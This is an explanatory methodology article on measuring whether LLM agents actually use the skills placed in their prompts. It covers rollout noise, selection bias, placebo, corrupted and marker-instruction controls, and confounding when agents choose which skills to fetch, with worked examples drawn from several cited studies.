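standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*G* + *p_none*(1 − *p_none*)/*G* )

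When both true pass rates are 0.9 and *G* is 8, this is √(0.09/8 + 0.09/8) = 0.15. The measured gain on a single task can change only in steps of 0.125, so it can't equal 0.05. At these values, even a useless skill will produce a positive measured gain on about 32% of tasks and a negative one on another 32%. Roughly one task in ten will have a measured gain of 0.25 or more.

*SkillScaffold* measured this kind of noise by estimating the gain from the same skill on the same task twice, using separate rollouts. The two estimates had opposite signs 23% of the time with one rollout per condition and still 16% of the time with eight. The paper also tried to rank several candidate skills for each task. At least some of the candidates' scores differed on 32% of tasks with 5 extra rollouts per task, and on only 55% with 40.

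Averaging over many tasks reduces the noise, but a single run of a large benchmark is still quite noisy. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each agent configuration ten times on all 500 tasks, and the best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. If a tester runs the benchmark once with the skill and once without it and finds a gain of three points, the gain could easily be due to chance.

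### The error from sorting and measuring with the same rollouts

Sorting tasks by difficulty introduces an error that averaging does not remove. Some tasks land in the easy group because the agent was lucky in the rollouts used for sorting. If the tester reuses those rollouts to measure success with the skill, the luck inflates *p* but not the success rate in the new rollouts without the skill.

Suppose every task has a true pass rate of 0.75 with or without the skill, and a task counts as easy if at least seven of eight attempts succeed. The chance of eight successes is 0.100 and the chance of seven is 0.267, so about 37% of tasks qualify. Their average observed pass rate is

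(0.100 × 1 + 0.267 × 0.875) / 0.367 ≈ 0.909

The rollouts without the skill average 0.75, so a useless skill appears to raise the average by about 0.16. Running more tasks makes this estimate more precise but does not correct the error.

The error depends on the threshold and the mix of tasks. Under the moving-threshold rule, the threshold in this example would fluctuate around 0.75. Whenever it fell slightly below 0.75, tasks with six successes would also count as easy, and the false gain would drop to about 0.09. The error is also smaller when tasks differ widely in difficulty, because fewer tasks qualify by luck. If half the tasks have a true pass rate of 0.95 and half 0.5, the seven-of-eight rule produces a false gain of only about 0.03.

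To fix this, the tester can run fresh rollouts with the skill after sorting and use only those for *p*. With *G* = 8, each easy task then needs 24 rollouts instead of 16. A tester who can't run that many can sort on half of the with-skill rollouts and measure on the other half. Sorting by the pass rate without the skill doesn't avoid the problem. If the tester picks tasks that the agent failed without the skill and reuses those failures, the agent will have failed some of them by bad luck, and the measured gain will again be too high.

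Zhu and colleagues reuse their sorting rollouts, so their measured gains contain this error. It probably matters less in training, which compares each task's gain with a recent average, so an error common to all easy tasks partly cancels out. The error doesn't cancel out when someone reports the gain itself as evidence of skill use.

Using the same results to choose a skill and to measure its benefit can also bias the comparison. In *SKILLGEN*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) have a system write a skill, test an agent with and without it on a set of verification tasks, and revise the skill over several rounds. They count the tasks the agent solves only with the skill, subtract those it solves only without it, and divide by the total number of tasks. They note that this estimate is unbiased only if the choice of skill did not depend on the results. After eight rounds, the agent averaged 8.1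 points higher with the best candidate so far than with no skill, but 3.1 points lower with the latest candidate.

The first figure tends to overstate how well the winning candidate does, because the system selected and scored it on the same tasks. The system also compares every candidate with one stored set of runs without a skill, so if those runs scored low by chance, all the candidates look better. Ma and colleagues therefore choose a skill before measuring it on held-out tasks, where the average gain ranged from 3.3 to 10.1 points across eight models. A tester who tries several checkpoints or versions of a skill and wants to report the largest gain should likewise measure that gain again on new rollouts.

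### The ceiling on the gain

A pass rate can't exceed 1, so the gain can't exceed 1 − *p_none*. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time without the skill, the largest possible gain is 0.05, even if it follows the skill exactly. The same limit applies to averages, so a test on tasks with an average *p_none* of 0.92 can't show an average gain above 0.08.

In the SKILL0 experiment that removed skills from a trained agent, the benefit of having the skills ranged from almost none to nearly the maximum possible. On plain placing tasks, the skills raised success by 0.1 points out of a possible 9.7. On heating tasks, they raised it by 69.4 points out of a possible 74.2.

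In a pilot study, *SkillScaffold* first ran the agent on each task four times without a skill. Skills helped on average when only a minority of these attempts succeeded. When most or all of them succeeded, the average gain was negative, and even the best candidate skill added little or nothing. The agent had little or no room to improve on those tasks, which explains why the gain was not large but not why the average was negative. The negative average suggests that some of the generated skills interfered with an agent that could already solve the task.

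Testers should therefore report *p_none* beside the gain. They can also divide the gain by 1 − *p_none* to get the share of failures that the skill prevents. For example, raising the success rate from 0.90 to 0.95 is a gain of only 0.05 but prevents half of the failures. This ratio is very noisy when *p_none* is close to 1, so it is better to calculate it from averages over a group of tasks than for single tasks. Even a gain well below the ceiling doesn't prove that the agent uses a shortcut, since it may have internalised the skill.

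### How many tasks and rollouts

A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting a true gain at the 5% significance level. When pass rates are near 0.9, the number of tasks this requires is approximately

number of tasks = 7.85 × (*s*² + 0.18/*G*) / gain²

Here 0.18/*G* is the square of the standard error for one task, and *s* is the standard deviation of the true gain across tasks. If the skill helps every task equally, *s* is 0. If it adds 60 points on one task in ten and nothing on the others, *s* is about 0.18. The table uses *s* = 0 and *s* = 0.2.

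| Rollouts per arm | Gain of 0.05, same on all tasks | Gain of 0.05, varying | Gain of 0.10, same on all tasks | Gain of 0.10, varying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 566 tasks | 691 | 142 | 173 |
| 4 | 142 | 267 | 36 | 67 |
| 8 | 71 | 197 | 18 | 50 |
| 16 | 36 | 161 | 9 | 41 |

With eight rollouts per arm, a tester needs about 70 easy tasks to detect a gain of 0.05 and about 20 to detect a gain of 0.10, provided the skill helps about equally on all of them. If the effect varies across tasks, the numbers rise to about 200 and 50. These counts include only tasks already sorted as easy, so if 60% of tasks turn out to be easy, a tester who needs about 70 should start with about 120. Sorting also requires rollouts beyond those in the two arms.

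When the supply of tasks is unlimited, spreading the rollouts over more tasks is more efficient. In the varying case, detecting a gain of 0.05 takes 691 tasks with one rollout per arm (1,382 rollouts in total), or 197 tasks with eight per arm (3,152 in total). But sorting still requires several rollouts per task. Most test sets also have a fixed size, so repeating tasks is often the only way to gain precision.

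Running each task several times can make the comparison much less noisy. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models across many benchmarks, using millions of answers to individual questions. Randomness in a model's answers to the same question usually added more noise than the choice of questions did.

The same arithmetic applies to scores on a whole benchmark. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations above 1.5 points between runs of the same agent at temperature 0. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a tester would need about nine full runs with the skill and nine without it to detect a difference of two points, and about 36 of each to detect a difference of one point.

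Small test sets can leave large effects undetected. Zhu and colleagues had 53 unseen ALFWorld tasks, on which the trained agents succeeded roughly half the time. Measured pass rates vary more by chance when the true rate is near 0.5 than when it is near 0.9. With one rollout per task with the skill and one without, a comparison on those tasks could reliably detect only a gain of at least about 27 percentage points. Eight rollouts per task in each condition would lower this to about 10 points, if the skill helped all the tasks equally.

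The tester can estimate the standard error of the average gain by dividing the standard deviation of the tasks' measured gains by the square root of the number of tasks. This error covers both the randomness of the rollouts and the variation between tasks. An overall average can hide a strong effect on one kind of task, as it would have for heating in the SKILL0 experiment. To measure the gain on each kind of task, the tester needs enough tasks of each kind.

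### Single paired runs and flipped tasks

Chen and colleagues used a simpler design that did not sort cases by difficulty. They ran agents on each test case once with skills enabled and once with skills disabled, then counted how often the outcome changed. Their agents fetched skills for themselves, so the comparison measures the effect of having access to skills. Besides ALFWorld, they used BFCL, which tests whether a model calls software functions correctly over several turns, and Tau-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop.

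| Benchmark and model | Pairs | Success only with skills | Success only without | No change | Net gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, Qwen3-14B | 124 | 21 | 6 | 97 | +12.1 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B | 84 | 9 | 1 | 74 | +9.5 |
| Tau-bench, Qwen3-14B | 181 | 34 | 20 | 127 | +7.7 |
| BFCL, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 124 | 5 | 16 | 103 | −8.9 |
| All | 513 | 69 | 43 | 401 | +5.1 |

Chen and colleagues say skills helped in the 69 cases (13.5%) and did harm in the 43 (8.4%). The net gain is 26 cases out of 513, or about 5 percentage points. If the pairs are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 9 points, so access to skills probably raised success overall. The interval should be somewhat wider if the two models faced the same BFCL cases, as the equal counts suggest. The total also combines opposite results, since access to skills helped Qwen3-14B on BFCL and hurt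 Gemini-2.5-flash-lite.

Even for one model and one benchmark, whether skills seem to help can depend on which runs the tester compares. In the paper's main ALFWorld results, enabling skills lowered the Qwen3-8B agent's success rate from 78.9% to 75.8%, but in the 84 pairs it was 9.5 points higher with skills. Different tasks or a different version of the agent might explain this. Chen and colleagues also left out BFCL cases that lacked a necessary function or parameter, because a skill could not have helped there, so the BFCL percentages do not apply to the full benchmark. Limiting the comparison further to runs in which the agent fetched a skill would add another bias, because the agent determines which runs are included.

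In each of the 43 losses, the agent succeeded without the skill and failed with it. That doesn't show that the skill harmed the task, which Zhang defines as lowering its expected success rate. If an agent succeeds half the time on a task, with or without the skill, and the two runs are independent, 25% of pairs will be losses.

This percentage also depends on how the tester links the runs. If a shared seed made both runs always succeed or fail together, there would be no flips, and if it made them always differ, half of the pairs would count as losses. The average gain is zero in all three cases. On easy tasks with a true pass rate of 0.9 both with and without the skill, independent single runs produce 9% apparent losses and 9% apparent gains. Chen and colleagues' 8.4% is hard to interpret without knowing how often two runs under the same condition disagree. They report using greedy decoding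 (equivalent to temperature 0) for their ALFWorld and BFCL evaluations, but that doesn't guarantee identical runs.

Running each task a few times per arm doesn't solve the problem. In an example from Zhang, every task has a true pass rate of 50% in both arms, and the tester runs each arm three times. The arms tie with probability 20/64, and each is equally likely to come out ahead in the other 44/64 of cases. The skill therefore appears to make 22/64 of tasks worse, or about 34%, although it harms none of them. With more tasks, this share gets closer to 34% rather than to zero. With eight runs per arm and a pass rate of 90%, about 32% of tasks still look worse by chance.

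A tester can measure this background rate by running the with-skill arm twice and counting the flips between the two runs. Only flips beyond that number suggest that the skill changed anything. To estimate how many tasks the skill harms, Zhang proposes calculating a confidence interval for each task's gain, wide enough that all the intervals are likely to be correct at once. The tester then reports the share of tasks whose whole interval lies below zero as confidently degraded, and the share with any part of the interval below zero as possibly degraded. The true share of harmed tasks lies between the two.

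With eight rollouts per arm and 71 tasks with pass rates near 0.9, each task's confidence interval extends roughly 0.5 on either side of the measured gain, so only a task that loses more than half of its success rate would count as confidently degraded. Rerunning both arms on only the tasks that look worst would take fewer rollouts than adding more to every task. The new comparison must exclude the old runs, because including them would bring back the error from selecting the worst-looking tasks.

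## Replacing the skill with an empty, wrong or new one

Removing a skill also makes the prompt shorter and unfamiliar to the agent, so its success rate may fall even if it never used the skill's content. A tester can check whether the content mattered by keeping the skills section and replacing its text.

How the skill is removed also matters. In its no-skill arm, *Agent Skills Matter* (2026) leaves the skill installed and adds a warning that opening it counts as failing the experiment, even if the task succeeds. The warning appears only in that arm, so it could change the agent's behaviour in other ways. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) instead withholds only the skill under test and keeps any helper and decoy skills in both arms.

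The table lists six replacements and the result to expect from each.

| Replacement | What stays the same | If the agent uses the text | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler of equal length | Length and layout of the prompt | Success falls | Success is unchanged |
| Irrelevant skill | Also the format of a real skill | Success falls | Success is unchanged |
| Corrupted skill | Also the topic and most of the wording | Success falls, or the agent takes the wrong step | Success is unchanged |
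| Skill that contradicts a habit | The task and the format | The new behaviour replaces the habit | The habit continues |
| Skill with an added mark | The whole original skill | The mark appears | The mark is no more common than before |
| Unseen skill for an unseen kind of task | The agent and the format | The skill raises success on the new tasks | The skill makes no difference |

In the first three rows, unchanged success can also mean that the agent has internalised the skill.

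### Filler and irrelevant skills

Filler works like the placebo in a drug trial. It divides the skill gain into two parts:

skill gain = (usual skill − filler) + (filler − no skill)

Comparing the full skill with irrelevant filler measures the effect of the skill's content, and comparing the filler with no skill measures the effect of having any text there at all. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) used guidance about office supplies as filler. Agents passed 67.5% of data-science tasks with the full skill, 66.9% with the filler and 68.3% with no skill. The effect of the content was +0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.2 to +3.4) and the effect of having text there was −1.4 (−3.4 to +0.6), neither of which is distinguishable from zero. The agents may have ignored the skills, or the skills may have contained nothing they needed.

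*Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (2026), a study of a code-generation skill, recommends a placebo of equal length as a default control. It also uses a version with only the skill's labels, which helps to show whether the structure produces the skill's effect without the detailed instructions.

Filler can itself raise the pass rate. Chettupalli and Dingari (2026), in *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, tested a procedure for deciding which skills a public registry should list, and one of the filler skills they used as placebos raised the pass rate enough for the procedure to admit it. Even a vague reminder to check one's work could help, so filler should be unrelated to the task, and testers should try more than one.

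An agent trained only with household skills may do worse when given office-supply advice instead, simply because the text is unfamiliar. A real skill for another kind of task, in the usual format, is closer to what the agent saw in training. In ALFWorld, for example, a tester could give the agent the lamp skill during a heating task. However, that skill may not be wholly irrelevant, since advice on finding a lamp may also help the agent find a potato.

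### Corrupted skills

A corrupted skill keeps the topic but changes a step, so an agent that follows it makes a mistake. This test can show that an agent reads the skill even when its score without the skill is already too high for the no-skill test to show a gain.

*Skill Use or Skill Theater?* (Hu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve general-purpose models on 300 true-or-false logic problems with different versions of a skill. The correct skill describes how to reason forward from facts and rules. The corrupted version also allows the model to apply a rule backwards, which starts a chain of reasoning that ends in the wrong answer. Two other versions separate the skill's name from its content. The table shows accuracy without a skill for three of the models, and the change in percentage points with each version.

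| Version of the skill | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy, %) | 29 | 57 | 100 |
| Correct | +52 | +17 | −1 |
| Correct procedure, wrong name | +50 | +16 | −1 |
| Wrong procedure, correct name | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Corrupted | +50 | +15 | −19 |

For GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the benefit clearly comes from the procedure, because it remains when the name changes and disappears when the procedure changes. GPT-5-mini shows why easy tasks need more than a no-skill test. It solved every problem without a skill, so the correct skill could not help and the no-skill test would have shown no sign of use. But the corrupted skill lowered its accuracy by 19 points, which shows that the text was affecting its answers.

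The other two models did almost as well with the corrupted skill as with the correct one. They did much worse without any skill, so they had not ignored the corrupted one. They probably used the correct part of the procedure and didn't follow the bad rule. If an agent succeeds just as often with a corrupted skill, that is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't read its skills, especially when most of the text is still correct.

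An average can also hide changes in both directions. Given the wrong procedure under the correct name, Qwen2.5-7B corrected 42 answers and spoiled 46. The text evidently affected the model, but almost any change to a prompt will alter some answers. Hu and colleagues therefore include a paraphrase of the correct skill to show how much the wording alone matters.

A tester should also check that a corrupted skill hurts performance when an agent follows it. Chettupalli and Dingari wrote one skill to lower performance on a set of mathematics tasks, but it slightly helped the model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

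### The content controls in Skill Following

Cho and Park compared filler, random and corrupted skills in a setting where the model searches for skills itself. The tasks came from MBPP+, a set of short Python problems with extensive tests. They chose two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-lite, that often did worse with skills than without. Both are general models that had not trained on the skills, so the results don't show what a trained agent would do.

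The search tool returned one of five things:

- **Normal:** skills from the ordinary library of nine coding procedures.
- **Empty:** no usable skill.
- **Filler:** uninformative text, matched to the skills.
- **Random:** well-formed skills with no relevance to the problem.
- **Corrupted:** misleading or inconsistent content.

Each condition covers 240 pairs of runs, 80 problems at a time. In every pair, one run had the search tool and the other had no tool. The third and fourth columns include only pairs in which the search returned text.

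| Model | Returned text | Success only with tool / only without | Change where text was returned (points) | Change over all pairs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Normal | 8 / 45 of 233 | −15.9 | −15.8 |
| | Empty | none returned | undefined | −10.0 |
| | Filler | 7 / 30 of 226 | −10.2 | −10.8 |
| | Random | 5 / 41 of 238 | −15.1 | −15.4 |
| | Corrupted | 8 / 29 of 230 | −9.1 | −9.6 |
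| Gemini-2.5-Flash-lite | Normal | 5 / 40 of 196 | −17.9 | −17.9 |
| | Empty | none returned | undefined | −15.4 |
| | Filler | 5 / 14 of 181 | −5.0 | −7.1 |
| | Random | 2 / 32 of 195 | −15.4 | −17.9 |
| | Corrupted | 5 / 36 of 180 | −17.2 | −17.5 |

In the empty condition, the search tool returned nothing but still lowered success by 10.0 and 15.4 points. Much of the loss with the normal library may therefore come from having the tool, but comparing that library only with no tool would have made the skills seem responsible for all of it.

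Corrupted skills hurt performance no more than normal ones did. If the models had been following the returned text closely, misleading text should have hurt them more. DeepSeek scored 6.8 points higher with corrupted skills, though this difference could be due to chance.

Gemini's score fell much less with filler than with normal skills, which might mean that the content of the real skills hurt its performance. But the normal runs used three different sets of 80 problems, while the other conditions ran one set three times. On shared problems, Gemini did 7.7, 14.0 and 3.8 points worse with normal skills than with filler, and only the 14.0-point difference was clearly distinct from zero. DeepSeek did 4.1, 4.1 and 0.0 points better with normal skills. Gemini also did better with filler than with an empty search, and content is unlikely to explain that difference, since neither contained any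 advice. Cho and Park conclude that the controls narrow down the cause of the harm but don't identify it.

### Rules that contradict a habit

A valid skill can require something that the agent wouldn't normally do. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) gives the example of Hugging Face's command-line tool, which was renamed from "huggingface-cli" to "hf". Without a skill, the agent reliably typed the old name, but with a skill that taught the new name, it switched across several commands.

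This test measures how often the agent adopts the new behaviour, so it works even when the agent always succeeds at the task. The tester first has to run the agent without the new rule to see how often it already does what the rule requires. If it does so in half of its attempts, compliance will be weak evidence that it is following the rule.

In ALFWorld, the new rule should change how the agent does the task but not the goal. Suppose the task is to put a hot potato in the fridge, and the agent usually searches the countertops first. The new rule could be to search the cabinets first, which contradicts the agent's habit but still allows it to succeed. If the rule were instead to leave the potato on the counter, the agent might disobey it simply to do what the user asked.

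An agent that acts out of habit instead of following the text may still have processed it, like the robots that reached for the old object even though the new one could be identified from their internal activity. If the prompt is long, as it was for the agent that cooled its potato, the tester should repeat the test with a shorter prompt.

### A harmless instruction that leaves a mark

The tester can also add an instruction to the skill that visibly changes the agent's behavior without affecting success. In ALFWorld, this could be "check the inventory just before the final placement", as long as the agent seldom does this anyway. An agent that acts on its skill will then make this check more often than usual, and one that ignores the skill won't.

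This test is especially useful on easy tasks, because a high success rate doesn't limit the result. It also needs few rollouts. If the mark appears in six of ten rollouts with the instruction and none of ten without it, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

The mark has to be a valid command and add few steps. Zhu and colleagues penalise invalid actions in training and limit the number of steps, so their agents may have learned to avoid actions that look wasteful. Such an agent could skip the mark and still follow the useful parts of the skill.

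The opposite mistake is also possible, because an agent may obey a simple command at the end of a skill without being able to carry out the procedure above it. A conditional instruction is more demanding because the agent has to connect the text to what happened in the task. For example, the instruction could be to check the inventory if the object came from a cabinet and to look around the room if it came from a countertop. Varying the instruction between rollouts also prevents a chance match with an existing habit from deciding the result.

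### New skills for new kinds of task

Testing an agent with an unseen skill on an unseen kind of task comes closest to adding a skill after training. But a good score on new tasks does not by itself show that the agent used the skill. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, an agent trained with GRPO and a memory of earlier attempts, but no skills, completed 25 of the unseen ALFWorld tasks, one more than the SkillRL agent. The tester therefore needs to run the same agent on the same tasks without the skill, and preferably also with an irrelevant skill.

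Even then, the skill may add nothing because the model already knows what the skill contains. A language model can know that a microwave heats food without any ALFWorld training. A better test skill contains something the agent can't guess, such as which of six identical cabinets holds the mugs. The agent could still find the mugs by searching, so the tester should record how many steps it takes as well as whether it succeeds.

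A small gain can also mean that the agent understood the skill but couldn't carry it out. When Zhu and colleagues test on new kinds of task, the software searches only the new skills, so it can't insert an old one by mistake. This makes that part of the test easier than real use, where the library searched would contain both old and new skills.

### Confusable skills and large libraries

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied that competition on SkillsBench in *Demystifying Agent Skills*. They gave two agents, Gemini CLI with Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview and Codex with GPT-5.4, a pool containing the right skills for each task and distractors that were random, similar to the right skills or dissimilar. Both were general-purpose agents with no training on these skills.

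As the pool grew from 5 skills to 100, the share of used skills that were the right ones fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, while the success rate changed little, from 36.4% to 39.3%. With 100 skills in the pool, the agents still used 54–74% of the right ones. The share was low because they also opened many others. For example, an agent that opens one right skill and 29 wrong ones has a share of 3.3%.

Agents chose skills least accurately among similar distractors when Jiang and colleagues asked them to choose without doing the task. With 100 skills in the pool, 43.7% of choices were right when the distractors were similar, 69.8% when they were random and 77.8% when they were dissimilar. Success on the tasks themselves was 39.6%, 41.9% and 36.4%, respectively, so less accurate choices did not produce a matching drop in task success. Related skills may have helped enough, or the agents may not have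 needed the skills much. Running the same tasks without any skills would help to decide between these explanations.

*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) includes such an arm. The researchers ran three general models on 84 SkillsBench tasks, three times each, and made the skills progressively harder to find. The curated skills are the ones people wrote for these tasks, and the large library holds about 34,000 skills from public repositories. The table gives pass rates in per cent.

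| Skills available | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated, with an order to load them all | 55.4 | 38.5 | 41.2 |
| Curated, agent decides what to load | 51.2 | 38.9 | 31.6 |
| Agent searches the library, curated included | 40.1 | 33.5 | 26.7 |
| Agent searches the library, curated excluded | 38.4 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| None | 35.4 | 21.8 | 20.5 |

Claude gained 20 points from curated skills when it had to load them, but only 4.7 when it had to search for them. When it could choose whether to load them, it loaded all the curated skills in 49% of runs. Adding distractors reduced that share to 31% and lowered its pass rate to 43.5%. Much of the loss comes from finding and choosing skills, so the 4.7-point gain alone could wrongly suggest that Claude makes little use of them. Dong and colleagues make the same distinction in SkillBuffBench, which has one arm for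 skills selected by a person and another for skills selected by the agent.

Some agents are held back by something other than a failure to load skills. Kimi loaded at least one skill in 86% of runs when it had the choice, and ordering it to load them all brought no improvement.

When only non-curated skills were available, Kimi and Qwen did slightly worse than with no skills at all. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that weaker models are more easily misled by irrelevant skills. But the drops are only 2.0 and 0.8 points over 252 runs, so chance could explain both.

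### When an agent should disregard a skill

Following a wrong skill shows that the agent uses the text, but it isn't good behaviour. An agent should set a skill aside when it doesn't apply to the task, conflicts with the user's request, contradicts what the agent can observe or would cause harm. But the agent has no good reason to refuse a rule that is odd but harmless, such as a kitchen owner's instruction to search the cabinets first.

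Before the test, the tester should decide the right response to each altered skill. GPT-5-mini's 19-point drop in the logic experiment is good evidence that it read the skill, but the drop is also a fault. When a skill is corrupted, the best result is for the agent to complete the task anyway. Success alone can't show whether the agent rejected the bad step or never read it, so the tester should also give the same agent a valid new rule. An agent that follows the valid rule and rejects the false one is reading the rules and judging them. If it follows both, it is too obedient, and if it follows neither, the text is probably having little effect.

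### One agent under five prompts

Suppose a tester has an agent that trained with a heating skill in its prompt. The tester runs the agent on 50 easy heating tasks, eight times each, under five prompts. The numbers are invented.

| Prompt | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Usual skill | 0.94 |
| No skills section | 0.78 |
| Filler of equal length | 0.91 |
| Corrupted skill, with the fridge named as the place to heat food | 0.92 |
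| Usual skill plus an instruction to check the inventory before placing | 0.93 |

The first line confirms that the tasks are easy with the skill. The second shows a drop of 0.16, which on its own looks like strong evidence that the agent depends on the skill.

In the third line, filler restores 0.13 of the loss, so most of the drop came from the section being absent rather than from losing its content. The content accounts for the remaining 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.01 to +0.07 if its effect is similar on all tasks.

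An agent that followed the corrupted skill in the fourth line to the end would fail, because the fridge can't heat anything. The pass rate was 0.92, so the agent followed the skill to the end in at most 8% of rollouts. It might have read the instruction and recognised the error.

The fifth line tests that possibility with a harmless inventory check, which the agent has no reason to reject. The relevant measure is how often the agent makes the check, not the pass rate. It did so in only 8 of 400 rollouts, compared with 6 of 400 with the usual skill. The added instruction had no detectable effect on its behavior, so the agent was probably not acting on the text in these tasks. If the filler had scored 0.78 and the corrupted skill 0.30, the same drop of 0.16 would have been good evidence that the agent was acting on the text.

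## Checking whether the agent fetched the skill and followed it

Many agents decide whether to fetch a skill, and the log of each run records which skills they fetched. A tester can use the log to compare success with and without a fetched skill, and can check the agent's later steps against the skill's instructions. The comparison can mislead because the agent chooses when to fetch, and the check can mislead because the agent might have taken the same steps without the skill.

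### Three ways to measure the effect of fetching

From paired runs with and without a search tool, Cho and Park calculate three quantities, given here under plainer names:

- **Fetch gap** ("aggregate retrieval lift"). This uses only the runs with the tool. It is the success rate on tasks where the search returned a skill, minus the success rate on the other tasks.
- **Overall effect** ("overall skill-access effect"). This is the success rate with the tool minus the success rate without it, over all tasks.
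- **Effect on fetched tasks** ("retrieval-invoked actual-use effect"). This is the same paired difference, but only over tasks where the run with the tool received a skill.

If *f* is the share of tasks on which the agent received a skill, then

overall effect = *f* × (effect on fetched tasks) + (1 − *f*) × (effect on other tasks)

The fetch gap compares different tasks, so it also depends on which tasks the agent chose:

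fetch gap = (how much easier the fetched tasks are without the tool) + (effect on fetched tasks) − (effect on other tasks)

An agent that fetches skills mainly on easy tasks can have a positive fetch gap even if fetching them makes it worse at those tasks.

Llama-3.3-70B's results on Math500, a set of mathematics problems, show how far the measures can diverge. Its fetch gap was +14.2 points, but on the 99 tasks where it received a skill, its success was 39.4 points lower with the tool than without it. The published counts imply a loss of 44.0 points on the other 141 tasks. Weighting the two losses gives the overall effect:

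(99/240) × (−39.4) + (141/240) × (−44.0) = −42.1

The fetch gap was positive because the fetched tasks were about 9.6 points easier to begin with and the loss on them was slightly smaller.

No skill text reached the model on those 141 tasks, so the text can't have caused the larger loss. Qwen2.5-7B is an even clearer case, because it never received a skill on Math500, yet its success rate was 65.8 points lower with the tool. Something about offering the tool, or about how these models handled it, caused most of the loss.

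### Reversals among 17 models

Cho and Park tested 17 general-purpose models on three sets of 80 MBPP+ programming problems, the HumanEval+ programming benchmark, and Math500. Four of the models never received a skill on the programming problems, which left 13 to compare. The fetch gap and the effect on fetched tasks had opposite signs for five, six and three of these models on the three MBPP+ sets, and for three on HumanEval+.

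| Model and tasks | Fetch gap (points) | Effect on fetched tasks (points) | Fetched tasks | Success only with tool / only without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, first MBPP+ set | +31.6 | −9.1 | 77 | 3 / 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, third MBPP+ set | +46.2 | −23.1 | 78 | 1 / 19 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-lite, first MBPP+ set | +6.2 | −15.6 | 64 | 2 / 12 |
| Qwen3-235B, HumanEval+ | −7.0 | +15.5 | 71 | 13 / 2 |
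| Llama-3.3-70B, Math500 | +14.2 | −39.4 | 99 | 3 / 42 |

DeepSeek's first fetch gap, +31.6, is uncertain because it compares 77 tasks with only three. Judging from the percentages, it solved 50 of the 77 and one of the three. If it had solved one more of the three, the gap would have been about −2. The −9.1 is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −18.2 to 0. The loss on the third set is much clearer, with an interval from −33.3 to −12.8.

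At least three of the other reversals come from a net change of one task. Gemini's is more convincing because it appears on all three MBPP+ sets. On HumanEval+, all three reversals are in the opposite direction, so the fetch gap can also hide a benefit.

### Selecting runs by what happened in them

Cho and Park estimate the effect on fetched tasks by comparing each task with itself, and they call this effect "unconfounded" in their main text. Zhang objects that pairing doesn't remove all the selection bias. The agent decides during the run whether to fetch, and whatever leads it to fetch may also affect whether that run succeeds.

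Zhang's example uses a useless skill. Every run succeeds or fails on the toss of a fair coin, whether or not the agent has the search tool. Suppose the agent with the tool fetches the skill exactly when its coin lands heads, which is also when it succeeds. In 100 tasks it fetches about 50 times and succeeds every time. The paired runs without the tool have their own coins and succeed about half the time. The measured effect on fetched tasks is

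1 − 0.5 = 0.5

although the skill does nothing. Over all 100 tasks the two success rates are equal, so the overall effect is correctly zero.

The error depends on how the tester links the runs. If both runs of a pair used the same coin, they would succeed or fail together and the measured effect would be zero. The error would change sign if the agent fetched only when its coin landed tails. The same useless skill would then look harmful, with an effect of −0.5. Real agents may well resemble this case, because they have more reason to look for help when they are stuck.

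Cho and Park use the same random seed for both runs in a pair, but the prompts differ, so we don't know how closely luck matches between the two runs or how large the error is. The share of tasks on which the agent fetched the skill limits that error. Luck averages out over all runs, so if an agent fetches on 77 of 80 tasks, leaving out the other three can shift the expected success rate in either arm by at most 3/77, or about 4 points. An error of this kind can't explain DeepSeek's large loss on the third set. Llama-3.3-70B fetched on fewer than half of the Math500 tasks, so selection could matter a great deal there.

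Cho and Park concede much of this in their limitations section. They write that the measure is not an unbiased causal effect, because the run with the tool determines which tasks count, and that it is not a score of a model's ability to use skills. They call it a "protocol-conditional paired outcome signal", meaning it shows whether results were better or worse in that set-up on the tasks where the agent fetched a skill. They also list experiments that could narrow the cause, such as showing the agent only the skills' descriptions or supplying the right skill directly.

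Even without selection, the measure would give the effect of having the tool, not the effect of reading a skill. In Zhang's example, the skill descriptions improve every run but the full texts are useless, so the effect on fetched tasks would be positive even though opening a skill achieves nothing.

### Assigning the skill in advance

A tester can avoid the selection problem by deciding before the run which skills the agent will have. Dong and colleagues compare an agent's performance with no skills, with hand-picked skills, and with a library it chooses from. The task prompt never names a skill. The gain from hand-picked skills over no skills measures how much the skills can help, and the drop from hand-picked skills to the library measures how much performance is lost when the agent has to find them itself.

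*Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* separates the same two things by running the target skill alone in the workspace and then among plausible alternatives. If the skill raises success by 12 points alone and by 5 points among the alternatives, their presence reduces the gain by 7 points. Even when the skill is alone, a small gain may mean either that the agent didn't open it or that reading it didn't help.

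To measure the effect of reading a skill, the tester has to intervene when the agent asks for it. In the comparison Zhang describes, the tester stops the run at that point, saves the complete state, and continues from there both with the skill's full text and without it. Both branches must keep the same skill descriptions in view and have the same remaining budget, and the tester has to state how the agent continues in each. Because both branches start from the same state, the events that led to the fetch can't bias the result. The tester needs to run several continuations of each branch to average out chance. The result applies only to situations in which this agent would fetch a skill, which may be rare if training has taught it not to.

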